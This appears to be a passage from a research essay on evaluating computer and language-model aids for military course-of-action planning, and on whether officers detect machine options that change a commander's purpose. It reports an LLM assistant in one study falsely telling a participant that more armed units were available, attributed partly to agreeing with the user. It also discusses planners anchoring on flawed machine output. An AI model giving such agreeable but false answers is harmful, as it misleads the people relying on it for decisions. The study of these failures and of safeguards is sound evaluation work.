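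1. Before anyone starts planning, the commander who wrote the orders lists pass-or-fail checks for each version. For the crossing, the plan might need to remove any explosives from the bridge and keep the road behind it clear. For stopping the enemy, it might need to watch a ford upstream and prepare to destroy the bridge.
2. Staffs, programs, and staffs using programs each write plans. No staff sees both versions, and nobody gives the program a finished COA. The researchers record all the time spent, including data entry and editing.
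3. An editor puts every plan into the same format, with the same amount of detail, and removes every statement of purpose. Only the units, tasks, places and times remain.
4. Judges read each plan along with both orders and guess which order it was meant to carry out.
5. The judges then learn the correct order and grade the plan against its checks, as well as for feasibility and completeness.

The third step is necessary because a language model can copy the purpose into the first line of a plan without using it in the rest. The fourth step would show whether the purpose had affected the tasks. Judges who guessed at random would be right half the time, and with 40 plans they would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time.

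Some good plans would suit either order, since a battalion that captures the bridge intact and defends it well might serve both. Neither the staffs nor the programs should therefore be expected to reach 100%, and the staffs' result would be the standard for the programs. A plan's purpose can also be clear even if the plan fails to achieve it, for instance because it sends engineers to clear the explosives after dawn. The commander's checks would catch this.

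The checks need careful wording. In MA-Bench, some items described mistakes, so a "pass" meant the brief had made one. Agreement was lower on those items for both the experts and the AI judge, and the graders' notes suggest the reversed wording was the cause.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than CADET's. If grades again had a standard deviation of 2, researchers would need about 63 gradings per source, compared with CADET's 18, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. At four plans per judge, comparing two sources would take 32 judges. The gradings would also need to cover many scenarios, because 63 gradings of the same five plans would mostly measure how the judges grade.

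AI judges could reduce the cost of grading if researchers limited their discretion. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), AI judges ruled twice on the same 378 actions from an exercise with scripted players. When a judge could only adjust a number from a rulebook, 3–6% of the outcomes changed between runs. When it set the number itself, 14–16% changed. Totals can hide such changes, since a panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but changed the number of successes by only 8. Researchers should therefore give an AI judge the commander's checks and run it more than once. They should also compare its verdict on each plan with the officers' verdict, because a judge could be consistent but wrong.

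Suppose the officers identified the right order for 75% of the staffs' plans but only 50% of the program's, while both sets of plans received the same grades for feasibility and completeness. The program would have ignored the purpose, but an experiment like CADET's would have found no difference between them.

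## What planners did with machine options, and whether they trusted them

The judges who graded CADET's plans only had to read them, but officers in the trial at Fort Leavenworth had to turn CADET's output into a plan of their own. The changes they made give some idea of how far they relied on it. They used a system called ICCES, which linked COA Creator and the statement tool to CADET.

Rasch and colleagues worked with eight officers for three days. All were majors or lieutenant colonels from the combat arms, with 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. On the first day the officers trained in pairs for four hours. Most of the training covered workarounds, such as passing files between the programs and avoiding crashes. Rasch and colleagues thought a finished product would need less than an hour of training. Observers then split the officers into two groups of four with roughly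 equal tactical and computer skills.

On the second day, one group planned by hand while the other used ICCES. On the third day they swapped methods and worked on a new scenario of similar complexity. The trial therefore produced two aided plans and two manual ones.

Kott and colleagues later described the trial as having two teams of eight officers, one working by hand and one with the software, and did not mention the swap. The trial more likely had eight officers in all, because the earlier paper explains how the eight trained together and the observers divided them.

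### What the edits mean

The officers using ICCES changed only about 10–15% of the entries in CADET's synchronization matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. Consistent with this, the officers generally did not complain about the quality of the plans, and the edited plans led to about the same estimates of mission time and friendly losses as the manual ones.

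But the same officers had trouble understanding the matrix. Although its layout was conventional, it was unusually detailed and they found it hard to navigate. An entry they left unchanged is therefore not necessarily one they agreed with. They may not have read it, or may have thought it was wrong but not worth fixing.

These possibilities lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a matrix has 400 entries and the officers edited 50. If they read all 400, they objected to one entry in eight. If they read only 100, they objected to half of what they read, and the other 300 may contain another 150 they would have changed. Rasch and colleagues do not report which entries the officers read.

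The retired officer who reviewed CADET's matrices for the blind grading changed only 2–3% of the entries, about a fifth as many as the Leavenworth officers did. The Leavenworth officers had drawn the COA themselves and so had a clearer idea of what they wanted, which may explain the difference. With only two aided plans, this is only a possibility.

The officers also wanted changes made in the matrix to appear in the sketch and statement, but ICCES could not do this. An edited plan could therefore contain a purpose that no remaining task served. For example, an officer might delete a supporting attack from the matrix to save fuel, while the statement still gave that attack as the means of keeping an enemy battalion out of the fight.

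Rasch and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too few repetitions for statistically valid results and that personalities may have affected each group's work. The swap also caused problems, since the groups had become better teams by the third day, while the officers who used ICCES that day had gone a day without practice.

The trial produced no evidence that such software makes plans more predictable to the enemy, but nobody in it tried to predict the plans. The evidence on creativity is better. The officers could sketch any course of action they liked, and observers saw no sign that the aided plans were less imaginative.

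### Confidence and doubt among early users

Kott and colleagues say that CADET's users typically had it pause for corrections only the first few times, until they were familiar with the program and confident in its conclusions. Skipping the pauses is a clear sign of trust. It is also a reasonable way to save time if later plans resemble the first few, but an officer who has watched CADET expand three ordinary attacks has learned little about how it will treat a feint.

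While building CADET, the team interviewed experienced planners. Some thought tactical planning was more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others expected the software to help inexperienced planners. A third group feared that any plan produced even partly by a computer would be simplistic and easy for the enemy to predict.

Kott and colleagues say their blind grading addressed these concerns, but the judges graded feasibility and completeness, and a predictable plan can score well on both. The worry about predictability was reasonable, since CADET applies the same rules whenever it gets the same input. To test it fairly, researchers could show an opposing staff the first hour of several plans, some made by hand and some by CADET, and ask the staff to predict the second hour.

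FOX-GA left the final ranking of its options to the officers. Hayes and Schlabach had expected the user interface, including this kind of control, to matter, but its importance was still "a surprise (if not a shock)". Early demonstrations to military users went well, and Hayes and Schlabach scheduled a detailed evaluation for the summer of 1998.

*Designing Experience-Centered Planning Support Systems* (Fiebig, 1999) describes two evaluations of the program, by then called Fox. Expert users considered a significantly wider range of friendly COAs when they had it. The designers had intended this, and it helps a staff that would otherwise look at one or two options. This finding doesn't show how many of the machine's options the experts would have adopted, or whether they checked them against a commander's purpose.

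### Weasel and the missing enemy plans

A better-documented experiment tested Weasel, a companion program that helps analysts generate the enemy COAs FOX-GA needs. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder explain in *Weasel* that even expert analysts sometimes overlook an important enemy option, often because they have fixed on an assumption without noticing. Weasel lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits a given set of assumptions. The user can switch some assumptions on or off, such as whether the enemy will cover every avenue of approach.

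Eighteen people took part, half from the Army and half from the Air Force. Five had at least six years of military experience and counted as experts. The other 13 counted as intermediates. Each participant worked through three scenarios, using a different method for each:

- plan by hand, then choose between that list of enemy COAs and Weasel's
- plan by hand, then revise the list after seeing Weasel's
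- see Weasel's list first, then produce one

The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and methods. Two evaluators with Army experience scored every list from 1 to 10, and their scores correlated closely (0.90 to 0.99).

Weasel improved the scores overall, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large less than 2% of the time. The intermediates gained most, and with Weasel their lists did not differ significantly in quality from the experts'. The experts did not improve significantly, but there were only five of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

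In the third scenario, Weasel's list was deliberately incomplete. It contained four enemy COAs but none in which the enemy protected every approach. Five participants left out the same plans when they used Weasel. Only one did so when planning by hand. If the balanced design gave each method to six people per scenario, the figures are:

| | Planned by hand first | Saw Weasel's list first |
|---|---|---|
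| Participants | 12 | 6 |
| Left the plans out when working by hand | 1 | – |
| Left the plans out after seeing Weasel's list | 4 | 1 |

So at least three people had included the missing plans but dropped them after seeing the machine's list. This may be why Hayes and colleagues give the number who repeated the mistake as three in one sentence and five in others.

Some of them may have accepted the gap knowingly. Under the first method, participants had to choose between Weasel's whole list and their own, so anyone who preferred Weasel's other entries had to accept the gap too. Hayes and colleagues do not report how many of the four fell under each method.

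The experiment is too small to show whether planning by hand first helps. The researchers conclude that it gave no protection, because four of the five participants who made the mistake had done it. But two-thirds of all participants planned first, so chance alone would put three or four of the five in that group.

Experience didn't obviously help either. Three of the five experts left the plans out, compared with two of the 13 intermediates. If both groups were equally likely to make the mistake, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about one time in ten. Experts might be more willing to judge a shorter list good enough, but there were too few participants to tell.

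The average quality of the lists did not fall in this scenario. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list does less harm than a single risky recommendation. That may be true of the list itself, but the omissions could do more harm in the next step. If no enemy plan on the list covers every avenue, FOX-GA will give too high a score to a friendly COA that depends on an open avenue.

### The pilots and the poor route

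Hayes and colleagues were following up earlier work on airline flights. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues had 30 airline pilots reroute an aircraft already in the air, for instance to avoid a storm. They compared three versions of a planning program. In the first, pilots explored routes on their own. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the route that used the least fuel within those limits. The third was the same as the second, except that it displayed a recommended route automatically.

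One of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With so few pilots, that could mean four pilots rather than one, or eight rather than two, but it is a large effect for people working in their own profession. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground.

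According to Hayes and colleagues' summary of the work, the program improved the average result but sometimes failed because its model lacked something important. Its poor routes saved fuel but were riskier than human planners would normally accept. They met every limit the pilot had entered but not everything the pilot had in mind. Of the results in all the experiments, these routes come closest to a plan that follows a commander's guidance literally and defeats its purpose.

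Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, draw on both groups to explain what went wrong. An early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. This is a serious problem for human review, in which an officer is supposed to compare a machine's option with the commander's purpose. If the officer has seen the option first, it may already have influenced how he or she reads the purpose, making the two appear to match.

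### Officers planning with language models

Most of the recent evidence from military staffs comes from teaching exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025, for officers learning to work on the staff of a theater army. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The organizers discouraged the team from using it at first, but as soon as they allowed it, the team asked the model for a solution.

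The model's first plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, as the team realized about 30 minutes into play. One member still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the plan had anchored the team's thinking and delayed necessary changes, and that the team nearly lost the game as a result.

The team found the flaw, which several of Weasel's users failed to do. But a shortage of resources becomes obvious once players try to move forces they don't have. If the model had changed the purpose of the operation instead, they might have played to the end without noticing.

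In an exercise on July 1, student Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply adopt the model's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive. Neither the students nor the model considered Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf blame this omission on the model's way of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the students and the model had the same incomplete briefing. If so, asking the model for a second opinion was unlikely to fill the gap.

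Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they use these stories to argue against handing staff work to AI agents. Still, the first story closely resembles the flight-planning result, and they were describing what they had seen outside a laboratory.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives better numbers, but its ten participants were employees of the simulation company CAE with no military experience. The participants guarded a sensitive site in a simulation, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard and other units to deal with intruders, accidents and false alarms. In half the runs, a language model suggested the next step and answered questions.

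| Result when threats were frequent | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 42% | 41% |

Each ten-minute run had 14 threats, so the drop in the first row means about two fewer investigations. Most of the suggestions appeared credible, but reading them took time. Participants spent about 20% of the run looking at the assistant, which left less time to watch the site. They asked it roughly one substantial question per run.

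Participants' trust in the assistant fell from 70 points when threats were few to 52.5 when they were frequent. An assistant that people trust less when they are busy is of limited use to a headquarters in battle. But the task may have been too simple to need advice, and the assistant presented its advice as dense text in a separate window. A better interface might have produced a different result, as FOX-GA's designers would probably have predicted.

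The assistant also gave false information. The site had one armed unit, but when a participant asked whether more were available, it answered yes. Price and colleagues attribute this partly to language models' tendency to agree with the user. The same tendency could make a model unreliable at checking whether its own plan fits the commander's intent, because an officer may suggest the answer in the question, for example by asking "This still meets the commander's intent, doesn't it?"

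The Air Force also planned to record how confident operators were in the software's solutions during at least one of its DASH experiments. Confidence would have been a more direct measure of trust than speed or validity, but no figures seem to be public.

### No test of a changed purpose

No published trial appears to have given planners an option that reinterpreted their guidance and then measured whether they noticed or accepted it. The officers who used ICCES drew their own COAs, and the researchers planted no errors. The Weasel experiment came closest in method because it included a flawed machine answer and counted the participants who repeated the flaw. But that answer concerned what the enemy might do, and the experiment included no commander's intent that the machine could reinterpret. The flight-planning experiments included an option that met the stated limits and missed an unstated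 aim, but the planners were civilians. The flaw at the Army War College was not introduced deliberately.

These results are still concerning, because people accepted flaws that were probably easier to see than a changed purpose. There is some sign on the screen when an enemy plan is omitted or a route passes near a storm, but an option that changes the purpose can still have feasible tasks, enough fuel and a convincing explanation.

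A suitable trial would be simple to design. Officers would receive an order to seize a bridge so that their own division could cross it, then see several machine-made COAs. One COA would protect the bridge for half the officers, while for the other half it would call for destroying the bridge after capturing it and give a plausible reason about stopping the enemy. The researchers would count how many officers objected to that COA and how many chose it.

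They would also have to count objections to the unaltered COA, because an officer who objects to everything will catch every change. At the end, each officer would write down the purpose from memory. If officers who saw the altered COA wrote about stopping the enemy more often than those who saw the unaltered one, the option had changed their understanding of the order.

The same trial could test a safeguard by giving it to some of the officers who saw the altered COA. If 30% noticed the change without the safeguard and 60% with it, researchers would need about 42 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many more than took part at Fort Leavenworth, but each officer could do the task alone in about an hour.

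### Checks a staff could use now

The simplest check is to show the commander's purpose beside every option, along with the tasks meant to achieve it. The purpose should appear in the commander's own words, since a paraphrase by the software could contain the same misreading as the plan. Nobody seems to have tested this. The only support is indirect and comes from the ICCES officers, who asked for the matrix, sketch and statement to be linked. With such a link, a program could at least warn an officer who deleted the only task that served a stated purpose.

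Staffs could also have the software mark its assumptions. Weasel did much of this by letting users open a screen that listed its fixed rules in military terms, and participants in the experiment also had the rules on a printed page. Five people still copied its mistake. The page may have prevented other errors, but the experiment had no comparison group without it. Hayes and colleagues leave open whether seeing the rules helps people recognize a program's limits.

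A reader given a list of rules must also work out their consequences. A more useful note in the third scenario would have been "This list contains no plan in which the enemy defends every avenue." A note for a friendly COA might be "This option assumes the bridge is not needed after noon." A commander could reject that assumption in seconds, without reading 500 tasks.

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to a model. The flight-planning studies support this, since people seemed less likely to adopt the poor routes if they had explored the problem first. Weasel's results neither confirm nor contradict it. Following the advice takes little effort if officers only have to write down the purpose and two or three things the plan must not do. They would then have a record from before the machine's option could influence them, which they couldn't get from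 memory.

Asking for several options offers limited protection because they can all share the same gap, as the four options shown to people in Weasel's third scenario did. The flight-planning researchers thought asking for several might help but did not test it. A staff that wants real alternatives would have to vary the assumptions behind them, for example by requesting one COA that keeps the bridge and one that gives it up.

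The flight-planning researchers also proposed having the computer criticize a person's plan. This resembles Surdu's division of labor for Deep Green and the way a Norwegian program called SWAP works. *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 52 cadets planned one battalion operation with SWAP and another by the traditional method. With SWAP, planners draw the COA and the software simulates it to show likely fights, losses and delays. Because the COA comes from people who have read the order, the software has less opportunity to change its purpose. But the planners get no help in thinking of options they have missed.

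Price and colleagues recommend automatically checking a model's output against the scenario's rules, doctrine and physical limits. Checking it against the list of units would have caught the imaginary armed units at once, and a similar check might have saved the War College team that half hour. Such checks are worth having, but they would not catch a plan to destroy the wrong bridge with real forces.

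Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to see models fail in training before they use them in operations. Instructors could also plant changes of purpose in some of the machine's options, then tell each staff how many it caught. A staff that found two out of ten would have good reason to review options more slowly, and its commander would know that a lightly edited matrix had not necessarily been checked.
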